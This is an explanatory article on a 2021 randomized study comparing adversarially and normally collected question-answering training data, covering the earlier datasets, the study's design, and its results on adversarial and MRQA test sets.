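# The 2021 Randomized Study of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering

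## Why researchers asked people to write questions that fool models

In adversarial data collection (ADC), people interact with a machine-learning model and write examples that they try to make it answer wrongly. The examples are then used to train and test models. In standard data collection (SDC), people write examples for the same task without interacting with a model. ADC spread through research on language in the late 2010s, and by 2020 several groups had reported that it produced useful training data as well as hard tests. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues compared the two methods in a randomized experiment, published as *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests and worse on a broad set of ordinary ones.

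### The task and its two scores

The experiment used extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a given passage. The best-known dataset for this is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers (people who do small online jobs) to write more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. One paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". A worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity". To find it, a reader has to see that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place.

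By 2019 researchers usually built such a system by fine-tuning. They took a model such as Google's BERT, already trained on a large body of general text, and trained it further on a few thousand to a hundred thousand passages with questions and marked answers. They then tested it on new Wikipedia questions written in the same way to see how well it had learned that kind of question. An out-of-domain test uses passages or questions from a different source. For a model fine-tuned on questions like the one about precipitation, questions about a product review would be out of domain.

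Two scores are standard. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference answer, recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer contains, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

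F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "New York" and the model selects "New York City", two of the model's three words match, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words appear in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, while EM is 0. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses the best match. It then averages the scores over all the questions.

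Partial credit matters in adversarial collection because researchers need a rule for when a model has failed. Both the 2021 study and an earlier project on the same task set the threshold at an F1 of 40%, so "New York City" counted as a success for the model. The threshold is a little arbitrary for borderline answers. If the reference is "gravity" and the model selects "vapor that falls under gravity", precision is 1/5 and F1 is 1/3, so the writer is counted as having fooled the model even though the answer contains the right word.

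### High scores from accidental patterns

According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 score on SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human score of 91.22 by September 2018, 25 months later. On a harder second version, which added questions with no answer in the passage, models passed the human score in 10 months. Few researchers believed that the models read as well as people, and researchers had evidence that some of the points came from something other than reading ability.

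The clearest evidence came from a related task, natural language inference (NLI), in which a model labels a hypothesis as following from a premise (entailment), contradicting it, or neither (neutral). Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses to fit these labels, and they often used negation to write a contradiction and added a purpose to write a neutral hypothesis. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote as a contradiction that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". A purpose such as "to help provide for her family" made a hypothesis neutral. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it still predicted many of the labels. A model that learns such patterns can score well on any test that shares them, then fail on text written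 by people with other habits.

Kaushik and Lipton, two members of the 2021 team, had run the same kind of check on reading comprehension in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018). They scrambled either the question or the passage and found that models often still did surprisingly well. On 14 of the 20 tasks in one popular collection, a model with no usable question scored above 50%. Scores dropped much more on SQuAD, where F1 fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question.

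SQuAD models did need the passage, but they were not robust. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but did not change the correct answer. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. A person reading for meaning would mostly ignore the extra sentence, but a model that selects the text sharing the most words with the question will tend to take its answer from that sentence.

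*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested a milder and more ordinary change than planting decoys in Wikipedia articles. The researchers repeated the SQuAD collection process, with nearly the same instructions and worker requirements, on New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, then ran more than 100 existing SQuAD models on the results. Average F1 dropped by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points, respectively, while the human baseline (the researchers themselves) dropped by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Models that did better on SQuAD generally did better on all three new tests too, in close to a straight line, so progress on ordinary data carried over to new domains, though a gap remained.

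Writers' habits remain a problem for dataset builders. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in hypotheses written by language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the words that signal a contradiction.

### The case for writing against a model

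Supporters of adversarial collection proposed using the weakness as a source of data. If a model relies on an accidental pattern, a person who can see its answers will eventually find the pattern and write an example that breaks it. Once the training set includes enough of these examples, the pattern no longer helps the model, and writers facing the retrained model have to look for something else. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Adversarial NLI* and added that a test set collected this way would keep changing, so it would not become outdated in a year or two as earlier benchmarks had. They also thought the game made crowdworkers try harder.

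Adversarial NLI consisted of three rounds. A writer saw a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. The model in the loop (the one writers try to fool) returned its probabilities immediately, and the writer could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each success, and a third broke ties, because the easiest way to make a model appear wrong is to write a bad example. After each round, the team trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process. Verified errors fell from 18.3% of all examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, where the passages were more varied. On Wikipedia passages alone, the third-round figure was 6.9%. Some of the first drop may come from the higher limit on tries, since a passage on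 which the writer kept failing could now add ten failures to the count instead of five.

The team also claimed that adversarial data was more "data efficient" than ordinary data. To test this, they kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced part of two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI, with the new examples. Accuracy on the three adversarial rounds rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, from 26.1% to 42.9%, and from 27.1% to 42.0%. Accuracy on the ordinary tests barely changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3% on SNLI, and from 89.8% to 90.3% and 89.7% to 89.6% on the two halves of MNLI. This is a good result for adversarial tests, since accuracy there improved with almost no loss elsewhere, but it is weak evidence that adversarial examples teach the task better in general.

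Comparing SNLI with Adversarial NLI also doesn't isolate the effect of having a model in the loop. SNLI's writers worked from short image captions, while Adversarial NLI's writers worked from passages of several sentences and earned a bonus for each verified success. Any of these differences could make one dataset more useful than the other.

### What happened on ordinary questions

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) was the project closest to the 2021 study. It brought the method to extractive question answering, collecting 36,000 questions on passages like those in SQuAD, 12,000 against each of three models. The weakest model was BiDAF, which predates large pretrained models. The other two were BERT and RoBERTa, a stronger version of BERT from Facebook. A writer asked a question and highlighted the answer, and the model gave its own. If the two answers overlapped enough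 (F1 above 40%), the model's answer counted as correct and the writer tried again. Only questions that the model got wrong stayed in the dataset.

Writers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The questions that succeeded required more paraphrase, outside knowledge and steps of inference than SQuAD's, and they were also harder for people. In a hand-labeled sample, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of the questions written against BiDAF.

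Some of the difficulty, though, came from the particular model rather than the task. The original BERT had failed every validation question, but when Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same data with a different random seed, it answered 19.7% of them exactly right.

The team also tested how well the new questions worked as training data for answering ordinary questions. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on 10,000 questions at a time, either from SQuAD or from one of the adversarial sets. They then measured the models' F1 scores on two datasets that people had written with no model present, SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, the second of which consists of questions people had typed into Google.

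| Training questions (10,000) | BERT on SQuAD | BERT on NaturalQuestions | RoBERTa on SQuAD | RoBERTa on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no model in the loop | 82.7 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.6 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.7 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 71.7 | 62.4 | 72.1 | 61.6 |

Both supporters and skeptics of the method could cite this table. Training on questions written against the weak model worked nearly as well on SQuAD as training on SQuAD's own questions, and somewhat better on NaturalQuestions. NaturalQuestions is the fairer comparison because neither training set came from it. But the stronger the model writers had to fool, the less useful their questions were as training data for ordinary questions. By the last row, RoBERTa had lost more than 10 points on SQuAD. Bartolo and colleagues suggested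 that writers facing a stronger model drift further from the questions people normally ask. They also acknowledged that BERT and RoBERTa might be too limited to learn from questions written to fool them.

The loss disappeared when the researchers trained on both kinds of questions together. RoBERTa scored between 86.5 and 86.7 on SQuAD when trained on the full SQuAD training set plus 10,000 adversarial questions, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. On the test questions written against RoBERTa, adding the training questions written against it raised F1 from 26.7 to 45.9. Ordinary questions outnumbered adversarial ones by almost nine to one, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when the shares are closer.

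*Beat the AI* controlled for more than Adversarial NLI had. Its 10,000 SQuAD questions came from the same passages as the adversarial ones, so neither passage choice nor dataset size could explain differences in results. But SQuAD's crowdworkers had written their questions several years earlier, on another platform, for different pay and without the screening that Bartolo and colleagues used for their workers.

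### The worst case and the average case

Many of the people behind these projects later worked together on Dynabench (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a website where anyone can try to fool a current model. The user reads a passage or prompt, types an example and marks the right answer. The model responds within moments, and the site shows its probabilities and which words most influenced its prediction. The user can add a note on why the model failed. Other people check the examples that fooled it, and once there are enough, the organizers train a new model on the collected data and open the next round. The site started with inference, question answering, sentiment and hate speech tasks. The *Beat the AI* questions became the first round for question answering, and in the second round people tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on those questions and SQuAD.

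Kiela and colleagues wanted to measure how models perform in the worst case. They called the average case "much less interesting" because a system used in a critical role with real people has to handle the worst case. A model that answers 95% of typical questions may still be unfit for use if its failures are easy to trigger. This argument is reasonable for safety testing but weaker for training data, where the aim is usually a model that does well across everything people will ask. Samuel Bowman and George Dahl soon criticized it as a basis for benchmarks too.

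Kiela and colleagues addressed several objections in the paper. They acknowledged "a real risk" that adversarial collection would produce unnatural data, and cited the drop in performance on ordinary questions in *Beat the AI*. Writers might also fixate on one weakness at a time, so that each new model loses what an earlier one had learned. The data might depend too much on the model in the loop, so they suggested using several different models at once. Adversarial collection was also expensive. An Adversarial NLI example had cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They thought it was "probably" wisest to train on both adversarial and ordinary data, and to test models on both. They considered a model in the loop obviously useful for evaluation but less clearly useful for training in general.

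The 2021 randomized study of adversarial training data was run largely by people who had helped promote such data. Kiela and Kaushik both co-wrote *Dynabench*, and Kiela had worked on Adversarial NLI before that. They and their colleagues built the study's collection site on the Dynabench interface.

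## How the study compared adversarial and standard questions

Kaushik and colleagues designed their experiment around three questions:

- Do models trained on adversarial questions generalize better to new kinds of data than models trained on standard questions?
- How much of the difference comes from people trying to fool a model, whether or not they succeed?
- Does adversarial data have a different effect as the only training data than as an addition to an existing dataset?

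A project can keep every question its writers produce if trying to fool the model is enough, but if only the questions that succeed help, it has to pay for many that it will throw away.

### Why earlier comparisons could not answer these questions

Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI* both took their standard examples from older projects, which had different writers and pay and, for Adversarial NLI, different passages. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues paid workers $2.00 for a task of up to five questions, which took 9 to 12 minutes on average. They discarded the questions that the model answered correctly, so nobody could compare a question that fooled the model with one that didn't, written by the same person about the same passage.

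The closest thing to a controlled comparison came from a different task, detecting offensive messages. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from people trying to get them past a classifier and 3,000 from people with no classifier to beat. The instructions were otherwise the same, and the points writers earned for beating the classifier had no cash value. Models trained on each kind of message did better on test messages of that kind. On comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which both models had also trained on, the standard model's F1 for offensive messages was 82.1 and the adversarial model's was 78.0. These results were an early hint of what the 2021 study found, but Dinan and colleagues did not report assigning workers at random, so the two groups of writers may have differed from the start.

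Their adversarial dataset also contained only messages that had got past the classifier, so it doesn't show what people tried unsuccessfully. About 18% of the standard messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round. People may have sworn less because they expected the classifier to catch it, or they may have sworn just as much and had those messages rejected.

### Collecting the questions

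The researchers used the first 100 words of each of 10,000 Wikipedia articles as passages. An article's opening usually has plenty of names, dates and places to ask about, and 100 words is short enough to read quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned each writer to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a later model trained to spot words that had been replaced), and the third wrote questions with no model present. Before collection began, the researchers fine-tuned both models on the same 23,100 examples from NaturalQuestions. All three groups worked from the same pool of passages. For each passage, a writer wrote five questions and highlighted the answers.

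Every writer earned $0.75 per passage. Writers in the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so someone who fooled it with all five questions doubled their pay to $1.50. A question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer had an F1 below 40%. Unlike in *Beat the AI*, writers who failed to fool the model still submitted all five questions and received the base pay, so questions that didn't fool the model stayed in the data.

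The team collected slightly more than 150,000 questions before selecting any for training, about five from each of three groups on each of 10,000 passages. The work involved 984 people, took seven months and cost about $50,000. Base pay for 30,000 sets of five questions accounts for $22,500 of that, and the rest presumably went on bonuses, quality checks and fees.

### How much checking the questions got

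Separate workers checked about 20% of the questions. That is a small share for adversarial data, because a writer can appear to fool a model by highlighting the wrong answer or asking a question the passage doesn't settle.

Earlier projects give some idea of how often this happens. When Nie and colleagues had the model's apparent errors in Adversarial NLI checked, almost two-fifths were not confirmed in the first round, and about half were not in the second and third. People are less likely to dispute which words answer a question than whether one sentence follows from another, so the share is probably lower in question answering, but it isn't zero. When Bartolo and colleagues gave their validation and test questions to three other people, at least one of the three matched the writer's answer on 88.0% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85.4% of those written against BERT and 82.6% of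 those written against RoBERTa.

Questions with wrong answers are also overrepresented among those that appear to fool the model. Suppose writers highlight a wrong answer on 5% of their questions, and the model's answer differs from theirs on all of these. If 20% of all questions count as fooling the model, a quarter of that group is faulty. If writers with the same error rate worked without a model, a random sample of their questions would be only 5% faulty. If training on the questions that fooled the model gave worse results, some of the difference could therefore come from wrong answers rather than from the difficulty of the questions.

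In principle, the bonus made this worse. With only a fifth of the questions checked, most bonuses must have depended on the model's answer alone, so workers could earn as much for a careless highlight as for a clever question. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, paid the bonus only after other workers confirmed the label, and had at least three people label every example. They still discarded 30% of the examples written with no model, 35% of those written against a fixed model and 37% of those written against a model they kept retraining. Their task was inference, so these rates don't carry over to question answering, but the adversarial examples failed the same checks more often.

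### Building the matched training sets

The researchers built smaller, matched training sets rather than training one model on everything an adversarial group wrote and another on everything the standard group wrote. Using all the questions would have measured the effect of asking people to fool a model, whether or not they succeeded.

For each model in the loop, they kept the passages on which at least one of the five adversarial questions had fooled it. Call the number of fooling questions on a passage k. They then made three training sets:

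- The fooled set contains the k questions that fooled the model.
- The random set contains k questions drawn at random from the same five adversarial questions, whether or not they fooled the model.
- The standard set contains k questions drawn at random from the five that the no-model group wrote about the same passage.

For example, suppose a writer in the BERT group asks five questions about a passage on a bridge, and BERT gets the second and fifth wrong, so k = 2. The fooled set contains those two questions, the random set contains any two of the five, and the standard set contains any two of the five questions the no-model group wrote about the same passage. Each set therefore has two questions about the bridge. Repeating this for every passage produces three sets of the same size with the same mix of topics.

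The random set will usually include some fooling questions. There are ten ways to choose two questions from five. Three of those pairs contain no fooling question, six contain one, and one contains both. The average is

(3 × 0 + 6 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 10 = 0.8

fooling questions out of two. In general the average is k × k/5, because each of the k draws has a k/5 chance of picking a fooling question. With k = 1, a fifth of the random questions fooled the model on average, and with k = 5 the random and fooled sets are identical for that passage.

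Comparing the random set with the standard set is meant to show the effect of trying to fool a model. Comparing the fooled set with the random set shows the added effect of succeeding, but understates it because the random set already includes some questions that fooled the model. In the bridge example, the number of fooling questions rises from 0.8 in the random set to 2 in the fooled set, whereas a set of only failed attempts would have had 0. A small gap between the random and fooled sets is therefore weak evidence that success doesn't matter. A third set made only of failed attempts would have given a sharper comparison, although it would have had no questions for passages where all five fooled the model.

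The three BERT sets had about 11,300 training examples each, and the three ELECTRA sets had about 14,600 each. The selected passages also differed between the two models, so the clean comparisons are among the three sets for each model.

### Training and testing

The team fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each of the six sets, then repeated the process with the original 23,100 examples included to test the effect of adding adversarial data to an existing dataset. Nobody in the study had written questions against RoBERTa, so its results show whether questions aimed at one model also help a different one.

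The team trained each of the 36 combinations of three models, six sets and two versions ten times, because fine-tuning involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. In *Beat the AI*, when Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa ten times on the same 10,000 SQuAD questions, its F1 on NaturalQuestions had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so a difference of a few points between two single runs could easily be luck. The team collected the data only once, so the repeated runs don't show how much the results would change with different writers or passages.

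The researchers scored the models with EM and F1 on three groups of tests:

- Held-out questions from the study's own adversarial and standard data.
- The three adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI*.
- Twelve datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition on how well question-answering systems generalize, with material that includes news stories, biomedical articles, school exams and trivia.

The MRQA group is the main test of whether adversarial training helps on ordinary questions, but it isn't purely ordinary or out-of-domain. The question writers for one of its twelve datasets, DROP, worked with BiDAF in the loop. In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa's F1 on part of DROP was 39.4 after training on SQuAD questions and between 51.2 and 55.4 after training on the adversarial sets, so including DROP should favor adversarial training, if anything. Another dataset, NaturalQuestions, is the source of the original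 23,100 examples, so it is not a new domain for models that also trained on those examples.

### What random assignment established

Because the researchers randomly assigned hundreds of writers to groups, the groups should have been similar in skill, care and writing habits at the start. They also received the same base pay and worked on the same passages during the same project. If the full collections of questions differ by more than chance would produce, the cause is how the researchers asked people to write them. No earlier comparison of adversarial and standard questions for this task could support that conclusion.

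The adversarial and standard groups differed in several ways at once. The adversarial groups saw a live model's answers, were told to beat it and could earn up to twice the base pay. The standard group had no model and no bonus. If the chance of extra money made people try harder, or highlight answers more carelessly, that effect is part of the measured difference. A fourth group, with no model but a bonus for questions that other people judged to be difficult, would have helped separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of the model. This matters less to someone deciding whether to run adversarial collection in its usual form, which often includes a bonus.

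Because passages were selected by their results, the final training sets are not random samples of what each group wrote. A writer who fooled the model on four of five questions about a passage contributed four questions to the fooled set and four to the random set, while a writer who never fooled it contributed none. The standard group's questions were not filtered this way. The adversarial sets therefore overrepresent people who were good at fooling models, or who often highlighted wrong answers, even though the full groups started out alike. Comparisons between the fooled and random sets avoid this problem because both draw on the same people and passages in the same proportions.

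The selection also left a passage out of all three BERT sets, including the standard one, if no question about it fooled BERT. Passages with several dates or several people of the same kind were probably more likely to be included, since they contain more plausible wrong answers for a model to choose. The standard sets are therefore a fair match for the adversarial ones, but they differ somewhat from what a project would get by collecting standard questions on all 10,000 passages. The study also covered only one round of adversarial collection, as Wallace and colleagues noted, so the writers never faced a model retrained on their questions.

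*Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) reports a later randomized experiment on the same task. Like the earlier study, it assigned workers at random, drew all passages from one pool and paid equal base rates plus a bonus for fooling the model. But three other people checked every question, writers got the bonus only for questions that passed, and the team dropped the work of writers whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time. Unlike the earlier study, the experiment also kept valid adversarial questions that the model had answered correctly. These made up nearly all of the adversarial dataset, because only 1.86% of the adversarial questions were valid and fooled the model, which was much stronger than the models in the earlier study.

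In that experiment, adversarial training data gave better results than standard data on the MRQA tests, the opposite of what Kaushik and colleagues found. The better checking may be part of the reason, as may the decision to keep questions that failed to fool the model. But the comparison used only 2,000 training examples per method, and the researchers noted that adversarial data tends to have a larger advantage when training data is scarce.

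## What models learned from adversarial and standard questions

Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other questions that people had written to fool a model. The improvement is clearest for RoBERTa, even though nobody in the study had written questions against it. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores on the three adversarial tests from *Beat the AI* after training on each of the three BERT sets. The last row gives its scores after training on the same number of original examples from NaturalQuestions.

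| RoBERTa's training questions (11,300) | Test written against RoBERTa | Test written against BERT | Test written against BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled set | 21.9 | 30.2 | 46.3 |
| Random set | 21.3 | 31.3 | 48.0 |
| Standard set | 12.8 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Original examples | 14.6 | 22.5 | 36.0 |

Models trained on the fooled set scored 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points higher than those trained on the standard set. In their text, Kaushik and colleagues give the last two gaps as 9.3 and 6.2, but those figures match the models that also trained on the original examples. On two of the three tests, models trained on the standard set did worse than those trained on the original examples, so part of the gap comes from how poorly the standard set prepared models for this kind of question. The scores are also low, and even the best of these models gave the exact answer to barely a fifth of the questions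 written against RoBERTa.

The other two models gained less. On the hardest test, BERT scored 11.0 after training on questions that had fooled a model and 9.1 after training on the standard set. On the questions written against BiDAF, it did better after training on the standard set, scoring 30.1 compared with 25.1. ELECTRA followed the same pattern, but when it trained on questions that had fooled ELECTRA itself, it scored 10.2 on the hardest test, compared with 10.3 for the matching standard set.

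Results were similar on the study's own held-out questions. On questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 49.2 after training on the fooled set and 42.9 after training on the standard set. On standard questions, it scored 67.9 after training on the fooled set and 74.4 after training on the standard set. Dinan and colleagues had found the same pattern with offensive messages.

### Results on the twelve MRQA datasets

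On the broader MRQA collection, the standard questions were usually the better training data. These are the exact-match scores for BERT and RoBERTa after training on the three BERT sets:

| Test dataset | BERT, fooled | BERT, random | BERT, standard | RoBERTa, fooled | RoBERTa, random | RoBERTa, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedical articles) | 23.5 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
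| DROP (written against BiDAF) | 11.5 | 14.4 | 14.6 | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 20.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| Relation Extraction (simple facts) | 51.5 | 61.3 | 63.2 | 67.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 |
| RACE (English exams) | 15.1 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 28.2 | 31.6 | 29.5 |
| TextbookQA (science lessons) | 16.7 | 21.9 | 26.0 | 25.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| HotpotQA (facts from two articles) | 27.2 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 46.5 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
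| NaturalQuestions (Google searches) | 28.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 | 41.6 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 22.7 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA (quiz clues) | 6.1 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 42.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 16.1 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

BERT did significantly better on nine of the twelve datasets when trained on the standard set, the exceptions being DROP, Relation Extraction and NaturalQuestions. The standard set led the fooled set by more than 10 points on five of the nine (the paper's text says six). The nine seem to include only datasets where the standard set beat both adversarial sets. On Relation Extraction and NaturalQuestions, the standard set also led the fooled set by more than 11 points, but the random set came close to the standard set.

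BERT's averages probably overstate the loss. Its SQuAD scores had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across the ten runs with the fooled set, compared with 0.4 with the standard set. Some of the fooled-set runs evidently went badly, which can pull down the average. RoBERTa's scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.6 for either set, so its drop from 66.4 to 60.0 on SQuAD is a better guide to the effect of the questions themselves.

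RoBERTa's largest exception was DROP, where both adversarial sets beat the standard set, the random adversarial set by 13.7 points. DROP's questions were written against a model, so this result belongs with the adversarial tests. BERT didn't gain on DROP. The random adversarial set also helped RoBERTa slightly on RACE, whose questions were not written against a model.

On NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa scored about the same whether it was trained on the random set (48.1) or the standard set (47.9). Kaushik and colleagues suggested that this might be because all the study's passages came from that dataset. But RoBERTa scored only 41.6 when trained on the fooled set, which used the same passages, so familiar passages can't be the whole explanation.

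### How much depended on the model in the loop

The loss was much smaller when people wrote their questions against ELECTRA instead of BERT. RoBERTa scored 66.2 on SQuAD when trained on the ELECTRA fooled set and 68.4 when trained on the matching standard set. That gap of 2.2 points compares with 6.4 for the BERT sets. On SearchQA, the gap was 0.4 points for the ELECTRA sets (24.0 and 24.4) and 9.6 for the BERT sets (15.3 and 24.9).

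RoBERTa's unweighted average exact-match score over the twelve datasets is a rough measure of the overall effect. The last two columns give scores for models that also trained on the 23,100 original examples. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 when trained on the original examples alone.

| New training questions | BERT sets alone | ELECTRA sets alone | BERT sets plus original | ELECTRA sets plus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
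| Fooled | 38.0 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 48.3 |
| Random | 42.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 49.1 |
| Standard | 43.9 | 45.6 | 47.7 | 49.9 |

The standard set comes first in every column, leading the fooled set by 1.6 to 5.9 points and the random set by at most 1.3. DROP narrows these gaps. Without it, the standard set's lead in the first column is 7.3 points over the fooled set and 2.6 over the random set.

Questions that fooled ELECTRA did less harm than those that fooled BERT, although ELECTRA was slightly better on the original validation questions, with 74.2% exact matches to BERT's 73.1%. *Beat the AI* had found that questions written against stronger models made worse training data for ordinary questions, so that pattern doesn't explain the difference. The ELECTRA questions may have been more ordinary. After training on questions that had fooled the same model, RoBERTa got 65.3% of the held-out ELECTRA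 questions exactly right, but only 49.2% of the BERT ones. The ELECTRA sets were also somewhat larger.

Only RoBERTa's scores allow a sensible comparison between the BERT and ELECTRA sets. BERT scored 56.4 on SQuAD after training on 11,300 standard questions but 31.5 after training on 14,600, although the same group of people wrote both sets. ELECTRA's score fell from 58.6 to 34.7, while RoBERTa's rose by two points, as one would expect from a larger set. BERT and ELECTRA were probably trained differently in the two experiments.

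### Adding the questions to an existing dataset

Someone who already has a dataset will usually want to add adversarial questions to it, not replace it. Adding the BERT fooled set to the original examples lowered RoBERTa's average MRQA score from 46.6 to 42.2, while adding the random or standard set raised it slightly. On SQuAD, the score was 61.9 with the original examples alone, 58.2 after adding the fooled set, 65.3 with the random set and 66.6 with the standard set.

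*Beat the AI* had found that adding adversarial questions did not lower performance on SQuAD, but its mixture had almost nine ordinary questions for each adversarial one. The mixture in this study had about two, which may explain why performance fell. The share of adversarial questions can't be the only factor, though, because the ELECTRA sets made up an even larger part of the mixture, and adding any of them raised RoBERTa's average.

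Adding new questions didn't always help, whether they were standard or adversarial. On SearchQA, RoBERTa scored 39.7 with the original examples alone. Adding the BERT standard set lowered this to 36.0, and adding the fooled set lowered it to 28.2. The original dataset was about twice as large as the new ones, but size doesn't explain its advantage here, because RoBERTa still scored 33.8 with 11,300 original examples, compared with 24.9 with the same number of standard questions. SearchQA pairs quiz clues with snippets from a search engine, so questions that people wrote while reading the opening of a Wikipedia article may be poor preparation for it.

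Adding the original examples to the training data preserved performance on the original task. RoBERTa scored between 72.6 and 73.0 on the original validation questions after training on any of the three BERT sets plus the original examples, compared with 73.5 after training on the original examples alone. Without the original examples, it scored 41.4 with the fooled set and 51.0 with the standard set. The adversarial questions also kept their advantage on the hardest test from *Beat the AI*. With the original examples added, training on the fooled set gave a score of 25.2 on that test, compared with 16.1 for the standard set.

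These comparisons leave out ELECTRA because several of its scores in the paper for the combined training sets repeat other rows digit for digit.

### Does it matter whether the question fools the model?

Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model explained their results better than actually fooling it. The scores on the adversarial tests fit this well. RoBERTa scored 21.9 when trained on the fooled set and 21.3 when trained on the random set, but only 12.8 when trained on the standard set. On the other two tests from *Beat the AI*, the random set gave slightly higher scores than the fooled set.

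Much of the performance lost on ordinary questions came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa scored 6.4 points lower on SQuAD when trained on the BERT fooled set than when trained on the standard set, and 5.4 of those points were the gap between the random and fooled sets. That gap made up 4.8 of the 5.7 points lost on BioASQ, 4.2 of 5.5 on HotpotQA, and a little over half of the loss on NewsQA and DuoRC. It was a smaller share on the other two datasets, where training on the random set had already lost 7.9 of 9.6 points (SearchQA) and 5.8 of 10.2 (TextbookQA). Leaving out DROP, the step from random to fooled accounts for about two-thirds of RoBERTa's average loss.

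RoBERTa did better on all twelve datasets after training on the random set than after training on the fooled set, whichever model people had written questions against. BERT and ELECTRA did too when they trained on the sets written against BERT. The exception was ELECTRA trained on questions written against itself. It did slightly better with the fooled set on ten of the twelve datasets, but its runs varied too much for this to mean much.

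However, the random set is a poor stand-in for failed attempts because most of its questions also fooled the model. The BERT training sets had 11,330 questions on 3,412 passages, or 3.3 per passage, so a question drawn at random from a passage's five had about a two-thirds chance of having fooled BERT. The share across the whole set is at least that high because passages with more successes also contributed more draws. For the ELECTRA sets, the share is at least 74%.

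The near-tie on the adversarial tests was therefore between a set made up entirely of questions that fooled the model and one in which at least two-thirds did, so it doesn't show that failed attempts would help by themselves. The later experiment in *Models in the Loop* was small, but it is better evidence that they would, because adversarial questions made better training data there even though nearly all of them had failed to fool the model.

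By the same calculation, going from the fooled set to the random set replaced at most a third of the questions that had fooled BERT with questions it had answered correctly, yet RoBERTa recovered 5.4 points on SQuAD. The easier questions may have covered things people ordinarily ask, and the replacement may also have removed some questions labeled with wrong answers. So few of the questions were checked that it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

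### Fewer dates, more "what" questions

Writers who could see a model's answers asked fewer "when" and "who" questions and more "what" questions than writers who could not. The BERT validation sets had 1,130 questions each. "When" questions numbered 148 in the standard set, 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. In the same order, "who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, and "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587.

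Kaushik and colleagues thought that BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, and that writers noticed this. Writers earned a bonus for each question BERT got wrong, so they would have had little reason to keep asking when things happened. That would explain the drop from 148 to 103. The further drop to 50 can be explained without a change in writers' behavior, because the fooled set excludes every date question that BERT answered correctly.

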